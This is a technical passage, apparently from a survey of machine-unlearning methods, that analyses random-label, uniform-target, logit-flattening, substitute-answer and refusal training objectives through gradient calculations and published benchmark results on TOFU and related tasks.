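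Habbati and colleagues studied this loss in ResNet-18, a standard image network, which they trained to forget one class at a time. They focused on SalUn, a popular refinement that applies the random-label loss only to the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. Choosing the same number of weights at random worked as well, and so did updating all of them.

More importantly, they found that training on random labels changed the network's answers without erasing its ability to tell the forgotten class apart. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they could recognize the forgotten class from the network's internal activations about 52 percentage points more often than with a network retrained without that class. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the two networks scored about the same, but only because the retrained network also separated the missing class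 fairly well. About 92 per cent of the squared size of the forgetting gradient on CIFAR-10 fell in the last layers. When they forced the changes into the earlier layers, a simple linear classifier could still pick out the forgotten class.

### Random replies in free text

Random wrong answers are harder to choose for a language model than for a classifier with a short list of classes. Llama 2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and nearly all random sequences of them are gibberish. Wrong answers are also harder to define. "Cat" is the wrong label for a truck, but a random sentence about the WHO might be partly right, irrelevant or unreadable.

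Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, got around this by borrowing whole replies. They paired each forget-set prompt with replies to unrelated questions, which they took from a dataset of normal text. They called this random mismatch and used it alongside gradient ascent and a term that preserves normal behavior. Apart from constant factors, their loss is

$$L(\theta) = \epsilon_1 L_{\text{forget}} + \epsilon_2 L_{\text{random}} + \epsilon_3 L_{\text{normal}}$$

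$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F,\; s\in S}\big[-\log p_\theta(s \mid x)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{normal}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in N}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of unrelated replies, $N$ is the normal data and the three $\epsilon$ values are weights. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The first term is the gradient-ascent loss. The second has the same form as the forget term in IDK fine-tuning, with unrelated replies in place of "I don't know".

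Yao and colleagues give two reasons for adding the random term. Gradient ascent can suppress an answer by wrecking the model's ability to write at all, and training on grammatical replies, even irrelevant ones, should counteract that. Their second reason is about the size of the training steps. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the forgotten answer and $g_s$ the gradient of the loss on the random reply. For a small step of size $\eta$ that weights the two equally, the loss on the forgotten answer rises by roughly

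$$\eta\,\big(\|g\|^2 - g\cdot g_s\big)$$

With gradient ascent alone, only $\|g\|^2$ remains, and it is tiny when $g$ is small. The random reply can add to the increase if its gradient points away from $g$. This extra term also shrinks with $g$, although more slowly, and it can have the wrong sign. This can happen when both replies are ordinary English sentences, because learning one may make parts of the other more likely. Yao and colleagues say only that they hope the gradients of some random replies will point the right way.

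They tested the method on harmful replies, passages from a Harry Potter novel and false answers to factual questions. The table gives the results for harmful replies, on prompts from the forget set. "Variety" is the share of distinct tokens in those replies. The last two columns cover normal prompts and show the quality of the replies, as scored by a separate model, and their similarity to the original model's replies. Higher is better in every numerical column except the first.

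| Model | Training | Harmful replies | Variety | Quality | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | None | 47% | 0.787 | −3.599 | −0.778 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.118 | −3.838 | −1.034 |
| OPT-1.3B | With mismatch | 6% | 0.832 | −2.982 | −0.943 |
| OPT-2.7B | None | 52.5% | 0.823 | −3.610 | −0.825 |
| OPT-2.7B | Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 0.206 | −3.281 | −1.004 |
| OPT-2.7B | With mismatch | 3% | 0.275 | −2.959 | −1.164 |
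| Llama 2 7B | None | 54% | 0.355 | −3.338 | −0.421 |
| Llama 2 7B | Gradient ascent | 2% | 0.953 | −4.252 | −0.689 |
| Llama 2 7B | With mismatch | 1% | 0.240 | −3.438 | −1.319 |

Gradient ascent accounted for nearly all the forgetting. On one task, the mismatch term raised the quality score for all three models, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that it preserves normal abilities. The other tasks give weaker support. The term improved quality in four of the nine combinations of model and task, and similarity in six. For the novel, it lowered quality in all three models.

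The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the random replies in any of the three pairs of runs. For harmful replies, the OPT-1.3B run without mismatch used a learning rate ten times as high as the run with it. With Llama 2, the weight on gradient ascent was 0.05 without mismatch and 2 with it.

In a smaller experiment, Yao and colleagues replaced the random replies with a single template, "I can't assist it", and retuned the weights. OPT-1.3B then gave harmful replies to 1 per cent of forget-set prompts, and they found no significant difference overall from the random version. When gradient ascent dominates the loss, it seems to matter little whether the replacement text is a refusal, as in deflection, or an irrelevant sentence.

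Yao and colleagues wanted replies as different as possible from the unwanted ones, not an imitation of a retrained model. They counted blank or nonsensical replies as a success because they assumed the developer had no examples of good replies to train on.

### Random options

Multiple-choice questions bring back the short list. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, replaced the correct option in each forget-set question with a random one from all the available options. Because the draw apparently includes the true answer, about a quarter of four-option questions would keep it by chance. (Deeb and Roger's random-incorrect-answer method, as its name suggests, leaves it out.)

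In the same paper, Gao and colleagues could not apply this technique to TOFU, whose questions have no answer options, so they trained on random polite refusals instead. They describe this as one training method, but it is a random-label objective on some benchmarks and IDK fine-tuning on another.

The O³ system uses this method to handle a series of unlearning requests without a retain set. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only an adapter, a small set of added weights. A separate detector decides how strongly to apply the adapter to each prompt, based on how closely the prompt resembles the forgotten data. On CLINC150, where the model classifies the intent behind a user's request, accuracy on the forgotten examples fell from about 100 per cent to 10 per cent after the first unlearning request, then rose to 51 per cent after the second and was 41 per cent after the third.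 On TOFU, with refusals, it stayed between 12 and 16 per cent after each of the three requests.

The tasks differ too much to compare random options directly with refusals. O³ suppresses knowledge by design, since removing the adapter restores the original model. Gao and colleagues defend this by arguing that exact unlearning is often unnecessary and impractical, particularly when companies keep their models on their own servers and unlearning requests arrive continually.

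### Uniform targets

Suppose the developer draws a fresh label from all $C$ options, the true one included, every time a question comes up in training. The average loss is then

$$-\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log p_\theta(k \mid x) = \log C + \text{KL}(U\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

where $U$ gives each option probability $1/C$. On average, the random labels train the model to have no preference. A uniform-target objective sets that goal directly and avoids the noise of the draw. It also avoids the lopsided result of excluding the true answer. And it works in free text, because a model can spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary even when nobody can list the wrong replies.

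Yuan and colleagues did this for every token in the forget set. Write $P_t$ for the model's prediction at position $t$, $V$ for the size of the vocabulary and $T$ for the number of tokens. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{ME}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U)\right]$$

The subscript stands for maximum entropy. Entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_j P(j)\log P(j)$, measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when all tokens are equally likely. Writing out the divergence at one position shows the connection:

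$$\text{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} P_t(j)\log\frac{P_t(j)}{1/V} = \sum_{j=1}^{V} P_t(j)\log P_t(j) + \log V = \log V - H(P_t)$$

Since $\log V$ is a constant, lowering this loss is the same as raising the entropy. The loss ranges from zero, at the uniform distribution, to $\log V$, which is 10.4 for Llama 2's vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues credit the lower bound, which gradient ascent lacks, with preventing catastrophic collapse.

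The average includes the question's tokens as well as the answer's, so training also flattens the model's predictions of the question's wording. A retain loss is needed to keep this from flattening its predictions of ordinary language.

Yuan and colleagues chose the uniform distribution because an untrained network with random weights makes roughly uniform predictions and can't leak anything about the forget set. This target is clearer than the behavior of a retrained model, which nobody can predict, but it is also different from that behavior. On TOFU, the retrained model's guesses had an average word overlap of 0.41 with the true answers, whereas a model that picked every token at random would produce nothing readable.

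The uniform target did well in the experiment on real people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew. In the table, forget efficacy is one minus the average of several scores for how well the model still gives the true answers. Utility is measured on people outside both training sets.

| Method | Utility | Forget efficacy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.24 | 0.90 | 7% |
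| NPO with retain loss | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0% |
| IDK with answer-preservation loss | 0.53 | 0.82 | 34% |
| Uniform target with retain loss | 0.49 | 0.93 | 49% |

It was the only method that hardly affected TriviaQA. It also preserved utility through nine successive batches of TOFU authors, whereas the deflection method eventually failed. These results are good evidence of limited side effects but weaker evidence of removal, because forget efficacy is high for any reply far from the truth, including nonsense.

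### Flattening the scores

The order of the two distributions inside the divergence affects training, even though both orders have the same minimum. Suppose a model assigns 97 per cent probability to the true answer to a four-option question and 1 per cent to each other option. The gradient on the true option's score is 0.13 for $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$ and 0.72 for $\text{KL}(U\,\|\,P)$. Minimizing $\text{KL}(P\,\|\,U)$, which is equivalent to maximizing entropy, therefore starts slowly on the answers to which the model gives the highest probability. Both gradients shrink as the prediction approaches uniform.

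Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, dealt with the second problem by working on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion, called softmax, sets $P(k) = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ for logits $z$. Equal logits give equal probabilities, so they penalized the gap between the highest logit and the average one:

$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\Big(\max_k z_{t,k} - \frac1V\sum_{k=1}^{V} z_{t,k}\Big)^2\right]$$

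This "logit-margin flattening" loss is zero only when all the logits are equal. If the gap at some position is at most $\delta$, the most likely token can have a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + (V-1)\,e^{-\delta V/(V-1)}}$$

The bound holds because, for a given gap, the top token's probability is highest when all the other tokens share the same lower score. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a gap of 5 limits that probability to about 0.5 per cent, but a gap of 10 allows up to 41 per cent. The bound is therefore of little use until training has made the logits much flatter.

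Entesari and colleagues also say that the gradient doesn't vanish near the uniform distribution, which isn't strictly true because the derivative of a squared gap shrinks with the gap. The practical advantage is that, near uniform, the gradient on the top logit is about $2V$ times as large as that of the entropy loss, or 64,000 times for a vocabulary of 32,000.

Their other change concerns the retain set. Instead of fixing $\lambda$ in advance, they set a limit on how much the retain loss may rise and let $\lambda$ adjust during training:

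$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the retain loss, which they set slightly above the original model's retain loss. When the loss exceeds this limit, $\lambda$ grows and training shifts towards repair. When the loss is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training can concentrate on forgetting.

On TOFU's 20-author task with Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.96 for "forget success", which combines low probability for the true answers, low word overlap with them and a high truth ratio. NPO scored 0.74 and a retrained model 0.69. The method's general utility score was 0.73, higher than the original model's 0.63. But an automated judge rated its replies 7.7 out of 10 for fluency, compared with 9.8 for the retrained model. Entesari and colleagues attribute this to incoherent text on forget-set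 questions and treat it as a sign of success, though it is overshooting by the retraining standard. They didn't test whether further training or jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's restrictions) bring the answers back.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that most of this flattening is unnecessary. A model usually picks its next token from a small group of likely candidates, so raising the uncertainty among the thousands of unlikely ones hardly changes its output. Once the model gets the first few tokens of a sensitive phrase wrong, it is also unlikely to produce the rest.

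Their method, PALU, uses another language model to mark the sensitive parts of each answer. It then flattens only the first $N$ tokens of each part, and only over the $K$ tokens to which the original model gave the highest scores at that position. With $\mathcal{K}$ for those candidates and $c$ for a common target score, the loss at one position is

$$L_{\text{local}} = \frac1K\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}}(z_{t,i} - c)^2$$

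A KL term keeps the predictions for ordinary words close to the original model's. The method does not train on the remaining sensitive tokens. This saves computation, but the training never directly changes how the model would finish a sensitive phrase if a user supplied its beginning.

Zhai and colleagues varied each setting in turn. Flattening only the top candidate destroyed the model's utility, which they attribute to probability moving to near-synonyms. The gains leveled off at about 5,000 candidates and three tokens. The average of all the model's current logits worked best as the target, while a strictly uniform distribution disrupted the model too much.

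On TOFU's 10-author task with Llama-2-7B, PALU's forget quality was 0.71, against 0.63 for NPO and 0.002 for Entesari and colleagues' method. The last figure fails the benchmark's test, although that method had excellent scores in its own paper. The two evaluations used forget sets of different sizes and different metrics. Forget quality measures resemblance to a retrained model, whereas forget success mostly measures distance from the true answers, so flattening can score very well on forget success and still fail on forget quality.

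PALU overshoots too, but on a different measure. Zhai and colleagues calculated how often a forget-set text is more probable under the model than a comparable text that was not in its training data. A score of 0.5 would mean that neither kind of text tends to be more probable. With Llama-3.1-8B, the retrained model scored 0.36 and PALU scored 0.14. PALU had made the forget-set texts so improbable that they stood out, which could help someone identify them.

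### The obfuscation argument

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) objects to all training on false answers. It describes obfuscation as hiding a fact by adding distracting facts around it. On this view, teaching a model that someone was born in Lyon doesn't delete its belief that the person was born in Porto. The model now has two candidate birthplaces, and a suitable question may still bring out the old one.

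The paper's alternative is DF-MCQ (distribution flattening with multiple-choice questions). A language model writes a set of questions from a description of the person to forget and invents several options for each. The developer then trains the target model to give every option equal probability, such as 25 per cent each for four options. To stop the target model from doing this on every question, the developer mixes in an equal number of questions about other people and trains it to keep its original probabilities on those.

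Flattening trains a model towards a uniform distribution over a short list of answers, as in classification. This avoids having to define uncertainty over every possible sentence. Flattening adjusts the probabilities of all the options together, whereas an obfuscation method typically trains on one false answer at a time. The unlearned models refused to answer more than 90 per cent of the time, and on probing questions their uncertainty was close to that of random choice. The flattening loss contains no refusal text, so the refusals suggest that the effect spreads from multiple-choice questions to open ones, where an unsure chat model may decline to answer.

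The obfuscation argument is a persuasive warning, but it doesn't prove that fine-tuning on a false answer leaves the true one intact. Such fine-tuning changes some of the same weights that produced the true answer. If it replaced them with values unrelated to the truth, the mutual information between the weights and the true answer would fall, regardless of what the training text contained. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens. Flattening needs the same scrutiny, because a model can learn to give equal probabilities to four options while the information that used to separate them survives elsewhere in the network. A high refusal rate isn't enough to show that the information is gone, since IDK fine-tuning also produces one.

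### One consistent false answer

The argument applies most directly to substitute-answer objectives, also called counterfactual training, which teach one plausible falsehood per fact. With $a$ for the false answer, the simplest forget loss is

$$L_{\text{sub}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[-\log p_\theta(a \mid x)\big]$$

For Carmen Montenegro, $a$ might be a sentence saying that she mostly writes science fiction. The formula resembles the random-label loss, but $a$ stays the same throughout training, so the model becomes confident in a wrong answer. Fresh random labels instead leave it undecided between many answers, and a uniform target leaves it with no preference. Error injection is also meant to make the model confident in a wrong answer, but it edits selected weights instead of fine-tuning the whole model.

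In a well-known early experiment of this general kind, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich (2023) tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. They fine-tuned it on counterfactual outputs, meaning text it might have produced had it never been trained on the books. They estimated this text by comparison with a model trained on the books, so the targets were generic continuations rather than hand-picked false facts. According to Yao and colleagues, when asked who Harry Potter is, a model trained this way may call him an actor, a writer or a director, which they consider worse than giving no answer.

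Alternate preference optimization, which Mekala and colleagues published in 2025, trains the model toward a plausible alternative answer and away from the true one. It resembles DPO with refusals, but the alternative answer replaces the refusal as the preferred reply. Zhai and colleagues say it is meant to reduce the nonsensical replies that purely negative training causes. As with DPO, any forgetting may come from training away from the true answer rather than from training toward the alternative.

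A substitute answer can also help reveal the truth, because anyone who knows that the developer trained the model to answer falsely can rule that answer out. If the only plausible founding years for the WHO were 1948 and 1949, they could infer 1948 from a model trained to say 1949.

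## What the mathematics of each objective leaves unchanged

Whether training a model to refuse or answer falsely weakens the true answer depends partly on the loss function. Calculus gives the direction and size of each training step and shows where the steps lead if training continues. It can't determine what remains in the weights of a large network, but it shows which changes reduce the loss and which don't affect it.

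### One step on one question

A language model gives each possible next token $k$ a logit $z_k$, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities $p_k$. The cross-entropy loss compares this prediction with a target distribution $t$:

$$L = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k, \qquad \log p_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating, with the targets summing to 1, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k$$

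A gradient-descent step of size 1 adds $t_k - p_k$ to each logit $k$. Gradient ascent uses the true answer as its target and reverses the sign, so it adds $p_k - t_k$.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and its next-token probabilities are 0.90 for Paris, 0.05 for Rome, 0.03 for Oslo and 0.02 for "I", the start of "I don't know". To isolate the effect of each objective, we treat the four logits as numbers that training can change independently. Adding $\Delta$ to a logit multiplies that token's probability by $e^{\Delta}$, and dividing all four values by their new total makes them sum to 1 again.

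For gradient ascent, the new probability of Paris is

$$\frac{0.90\,e^{-0.10}}{0.90\,e^{-0.10}+0.05\,e^{0.05}+0.03\,e^{0.03}+0.02\,e^{0.02}} = \frac{0.814}{0.918} = 0.887$$

For deflection, the target is "I":

$$\frac{0.90\,e^{-0.90}}{0.90\,e^{-0.90}+0.05\,e^{-0.05}+0.03\,e^{-0.03}+0.02\,e^{0.98}} = \frac{0.366}{0.496} = 0.738$$

For random labels drawn from Rome and Oslo, the average target is one half on each:

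$$\frac{0.90\,e^{-0.90}}{0.90\,e^{-0.90}+0.05\,e^{0.45}+0.03\,e^{0.47}+0.02\,e^{-0.02}} = \frac{0.366}{0.512} = 0.715$$

The table gives all four probabilities after one step and adds a uniform target of one quarter each.

| Objective | Paris | Rome | Oslo | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.887 | 0.057 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Deflection | 0.738 | 0.096 | 0.059 | 0.107 |
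| Random labels | 0.715 | 0.153 | 0.094 | 0.038 |
| Uniform target | 0.792 | 0.103 | 0.063 | 0.042 |

Gradient ascent changes the probability of Paris the least, because the model already predicts Paris with confidence. The ordinary training gradient is therefore small, and ascent only reverses its sign. NPO's first step is the same as gradient ascent's. DPO with a refusal as the preferred reply lowers the probability of Paris to 0.829. Its step subtracts 0.5 from the logit of Paris, adds 0.5 to the logit of "I", and does not change the logits of Rome and Oslo.

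### Where training leads

The ranking changes if training continues. The end states are easiest to see under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. One unit of time in gradient flow replaces one step of size 1.

| Objective | Lowest possible loss | Logits at the minimum | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | None | Infinite | Rome 1 |
| NPO | 0 | Infinite | Rome 1 |
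| Deflection | 0 | Infinite | "I" 1 |
| Random labels (Rome or Oslo) | 0.69 | Infinite | Rome 0.5, Oslo 0.5 |
| Uniform target | 1.39 | Finite and equal | 0.25 each |

Under gradient ascent, the logit of Paris falls at the rate $1 - p_{\text{Paris}}$, which grows from 0.10 at the start to 0.50 when the probability of Paris is one half and 0.99 when it is 1 per cent. Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. By the time Paris has fallen to 1 per cent, Rome has 90 per cent, Oslo 6 and "I" 3. After that, each unit of time divides the probability of Paris by about 7.4, and the decline never stops.

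*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if gradient ascent drives a simple feedforward network's loss to infinity, the logits grow without bound, and so must either the last layer's weights or its gradients. The proof covers only pure ascent, but the paper also reports excessive weight growth under gradient difference, where a retain loss opposes the ascent.

NPO multiplies the ascent gradient by a positive weight that shrinks as the model assigns the answer less probability. On a single example, it therefore moves the parameters along the same path as gradient ascent, but more slowly. With many examples, the paths differ because each example has its own weight.

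Deflection slows down for a different reason. Its push on "I" is $1 - p_{\text{I}}$ and its push on Paris is $p_{\text{Paris}}$, and both shrink towards zero once "I" dominates. Deflection makes "I" the most likely token after about 2.5 units of time, whereas gradient ascent needs about 7.8 to bring Paris down to Rome's level. But gradient ascent cuts the probability of Paris to 1 per cent in about 11 units, while deflection takes about 38.

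Deflection also leaves the order of the other tokens intact. With $\tau$ for time, the gap between the logits of any two tokens $a$ and $b$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(z_a - z_b)}{d\tau} = (t_a - t_b) - (p_a - p_b)$$

Paris and Rome both have a target of zero, so the gap between them shrinks at the rate $p_{\text{Paris}} - p_{\text{Rome}}$. That rate goes to zero as the two become equal, so the gap can close but never reverse. Solving the equations shows that when "I" reaches 99 per cent, Paris still has 0.44 per cent, Rome 0.31 and Oslo 0.25. Paris's lead over Rome has shrunk from 18-fold to 1.4-fold, but anyone who rules out the refusal and takes the most likely remaining token still gets the right answer. DPO, by contrast, pushes Paris down but leaves Rome unchanged, so Rome eventually moves ahead.

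### The leak from excluding the truth

Training on random labels drawn from Rome and Oslo does reverse the order, because the probability of Paris falls below both and approaches zero while theirs approach one half each. The result looks more like forgetting than a refusal does, but it can still reveal the answer, as with the image classifier that never labels a cat picture as a cat. On a four-option question, picking the option that the model avoids would recover the answer every time.

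Someone can read off the answer this way only if they know which labels the developer drew from. In a multiple-choice question, those labels are listed as options. In open text, a city the developer didn't include, such as Madrid, also has a target probability of zero, so the correct answer, Paris, is harder to single out.

A fully uniform target avoids the leak at the output, because at its minimum the true answer has the same probability as every other token. It's also the only objective in the table whose minimum lies at finite logits, so training can converge instead of pushing some logits ever further apart. Training that stops early can still leak the answer. All tokens have equal targets, so the rule that preserves their order under deflection applies here too, and Paris stays slightly ahead until the gap closes completely. With $V$ tokens, the last part of the gap closes at a rate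 of about $1/V$ per unit of time, which is very slow for a vocabulary of 32,000. Working directly on the logits, as Entesari and colleagues do, is one way to avoid this slowdown.

### When the runner-up is a paraphrase

Rome, the runner-up, happens to be wrong, but in real text the most likely alternative to a true answer is often the same answer in other words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TOFU. The original model replied that Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes "in English to reach a global audience". NPO lowered the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then replied, "She mainly writes in English."

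They call this the squeezing effect. To measure it, they sampled replies from the original Llama 3.2 1B model, grouped them by probability and tracked each group during unlearning. The most probable replies were also the closest in meaning to the answers being unlearned. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these replies more probable. Gradient ascent later made them improbable, along with all the other replies, while NPO kept them probable throughout. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives the same effect for a single ascent step on free logits, and finds it strongest when the token being unlearned is already unlikely.

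*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "probability seesaw" in the five most likely next tokens of models trained with gradient ascent and NPO. Llama 2 often had several strong candidates for the next token. Training first suppressed the top candidate, and the second most likely token took its place, sometimes leading to an equally sensitive reply. Further training suppressed the new top candidates as well, until the probability lay on random tokens. Gemma usually had one dominant candidate, and suppressing it immediately spread the probability more evenly over random tokens.

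The free-logit calculation matches the first step but not the second, since it ends with a single dominant token. A likely reason for the mismatch is that a real model unlearns hundreds of answers through the same weights, so one update may raise a token's probability and the next may lower it. The evidence is fairly thin, because Xu and colleagues base the account on a few example distributions.

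### Text where an answer has already begun

So far the example has covered only one token. The probability of a whole answer has one factor for each of its tokens.

IDK fine-tuning trains the model on the question followed by a refusal. The first token of the refusal competes directly with $y_1$, the first token of the true answer. The refusal then continues with "don't know", so the contexts that the true answer's later tokens depend on never appear in training. For instance, no example trains the model to follow "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of" with anything other than "Historical Fiction". If every context had its own free logits, the conditional probabilities of all the answer's tokens after the first would stay unchanged.

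This explains why deflection barely changed the probability of the true answers as Yuan and colleagues measured it, by averaging over each answer's tokens. Lowering only the first token's probability in a 20-token answer can reduce that average by at most 0.05. The table shows their results for real people Llama-3-8B-Instruct could answer questions about before unlearning. All of the results use the ordinary retain loss.

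| Training | Word overlap with true answers | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.806 | 0.390 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.374 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.004 | 0.233 |
| NPO | 0.506 | 0.065 |
| Uniform target | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The two measures rank IDK fine-tuning and NPO in opposite order. The IDK model almost never gives the answer, but when given the beginning of it, the model assigns the rest nearly the same probability as before unlearning. The NPO model assigns little probability to the true wording but still produces much of it.

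The effect on TOFU was larger. After IDK fine-tuning, the average token probability of the original answers was 0.72, 0.60 and 0.74 on the tasks with 2, 10 and 20 authors. The starting model had learned to reproduce these answers, so its average was probably close to 1. A change to the first token alone would not normally lower the average this much, which suggests that some of the training carried over to contexts it never covered.

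The other objectives affect more of the answer because their training text includes it. Gradient ascent, NPO, the entropy loss and the rejected-answer half of DPO all act on every token of the true answer. On TOFU, DPO left the true answer with a lower probability than IDK fine-tuning did with 10 and 20 authors, but a higher one (0.84) with two.

A substitute answer can share its opening with the true one. Training on "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of science fiction" places the competing token where "Historical" would come. Unrelated replies don't share that opening, so in open text they, like refusals, provide no competing token at that point. To address this, Xu and colleagues split each training reply in two so that the model learns to finish a sentence that has already begun. The replies are vague, such as that a person "can be reached through conventional electronic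 communication channels".

### Comparing gradients in a real model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, compared the objectives without assuming free logits. Let $R$ be the prediction loss on some set of text and $L$ the unlearning loss. A small step of size $\eta$ changes $R$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla R \cdot \nabla L$$

They call the dot product the G-effect. A strongly negative value on the forget set means the step raises the loss there, as intended. On other text, the value should not be negative. They calculated it at each of about 60 training steps as Llama-2-7B unlearned 10 TOFU authors.

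For gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell to about −350,000, with damage of a similar size on the text to be kept. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to the factor $1/p$ in $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, which gives the most weight to tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. But the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which cancels the $1/p$ and leaves a gradient of $1-p$ on the logit, never more than 1. The damage more likely comes from a gradient that doesn't fade, acting on weights that the model also uses for other text.

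NPO's average weight fell quickly from 1 towards 0. NPO's weighting also tended to favor examples whose unlearning did little harm elsewhere, so it does more than stop early. But it gave small weights to some examples that the model could have unlearned with little harm elsewhere.

They also tested preference optimization, Maini and colleagues' name for the IDK loss. Its G-effect was only on the order of 10 and indicated forgetting only in the early steps. After that, training seemed to help the model relearn the answers.

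Their extraction-strength score supports this. The score is higher when the model needs less of the true answer as a prompt to complete the rest exactly. On this task, the score for forgotten answers rose from 0.77 to 0.84 after preference optimization, while NPO lowered it to 0.08 and gradient ascent lowered it to zero. The rise after preference optimization occurred in all six combinations of two models and three forget-set sizes. The missing signal on later tokens explains why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose.

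Wang and colleagues acknowledge that prediction loss may be a poor measure of the knowledge stored in a model. The G-effect is also a first-order estimate, and it measures changes in behavior rather than in stored knowledge.

### Shared weights

The free-logit example gives every prompt its own adjustable scores. In a real model, the last layer computes each logit as $z_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the internal state after reading $x$ and $w_k$ is a list of weights that serves every prompt. If training on $x$ updates only this layer, the logits on another prompt $x'$ change by

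$$\Delta z_k(x') = \eta\,\big(t_k - p_k(x)\big)\; h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

Suppose a second question asks for the capital of Italy, and the two questions' states have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. The deflection step that added 0.98 to the logit of "I" for France adds 0.78 for Italy. It also subtracts 0.72 from the logit of "Paris", which does no harm when the answer is Rome. The step therefore makes the model more likely to refuse the Italy question too, which accounts for the over-refusal that Yuan and colleagues had to counteract. Li and colleagues use a general version of this formula, which covers all the layers by replacing the dot product with a measure of how similarly two pieces of text depend on the weights.

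*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that loss-based methods can't change a model's performance on the forget and retain sets independently, because the two sets are statistically related. When the forget set is a random sample of the training data, lowering performance on it also lowers performance on new data. In logistic regression, combining gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set can move the model steadily further from one retrained without the forget set.

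The retain loss may even help preserve the answers the model is meant to forget. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 unlearning methods on three sizes of Llama 3. They measured the gap in log-probability between the true token and its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. This margin stayed above the retrained model's in 41 of the 42 cases, and in the exception, the model had collapsed.

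Their explanation is that many forget losses stop lowering a token's probability once it becomes unlikely, while the retain loss keeps reinforcing the phrases that both sets contain. About 44 per cent of the word pairs in TOFU's forget set also occur in its retain set. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the true token's log-odds have a lower bound. For some methods they could not derive this bound from the loss, but direct measurements confirmed the conclusion in 34 of the 42 cases.

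Deflection and random labels that exclude the truth fit Yin and colleagues' definition of a loss that stops pushing, because their gradient on the true token is at most that token's probability. The margin could still mislead for a deflected model. In the Paris example, "I" becomes the strongest competitor, so the margin turns sharply negative even though Paris remains ahead of every other city.

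Their remedy adds a term that keeps moving the margin until it reaches the retrained model's level, and it can overshoot. It made forget-set texts harder to recognize as training data for 13 of the 14 methods by the raw score. Only 6 improved when measured by distance from chance, because the remedy overshot in the same way as PALU.

### Matching an output does not require deletion

Gradient ascent, NPO, deflection, random labels and uniform targets share a more basic limit. Each loss depends on the weights only through the model's output probabilities. For a cross-entropy target, the gradient with respect to the weights is

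$$\nabla_\theta L = J^\top (p - t)$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. When the prediction matches the target, the gradient is zero, whatever else the weights contain.

Two networks could both answer the question about France with "I don't know", even if one has no trace of Paris left and the other still computes "Paris" in its middle layers and replaces it with "I" in the last one. Their losses on the forget set are the same, so the objective doesn't favor the first network over the second. The uniform target doesn't ensure forgetting either, because a trained network can match an untrained one's predictions without losing what it learned. Yuan and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly during training, but it doesn't target the ones that hold a forgotten fact.

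LUNAR and RMU set targets for the activations at a chosen layer instead of for the outputs. Earlier layers can still compute the answer, as long as the activations at the chosen layer match the target.

None of this proves that the information survives, since training may still damage it by accident. But even if a model's outputs perfectly match those of a model without the information, that does not guarantee the information is gone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) trained models to imitate an ideal reference model that lacked the unwanted capability, and found that the capability remained latent in them. Training another network on the unlearned model's outputs, which is called distillation, removed the capability while preserving the desired behavior.

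## Tests by questioning the model

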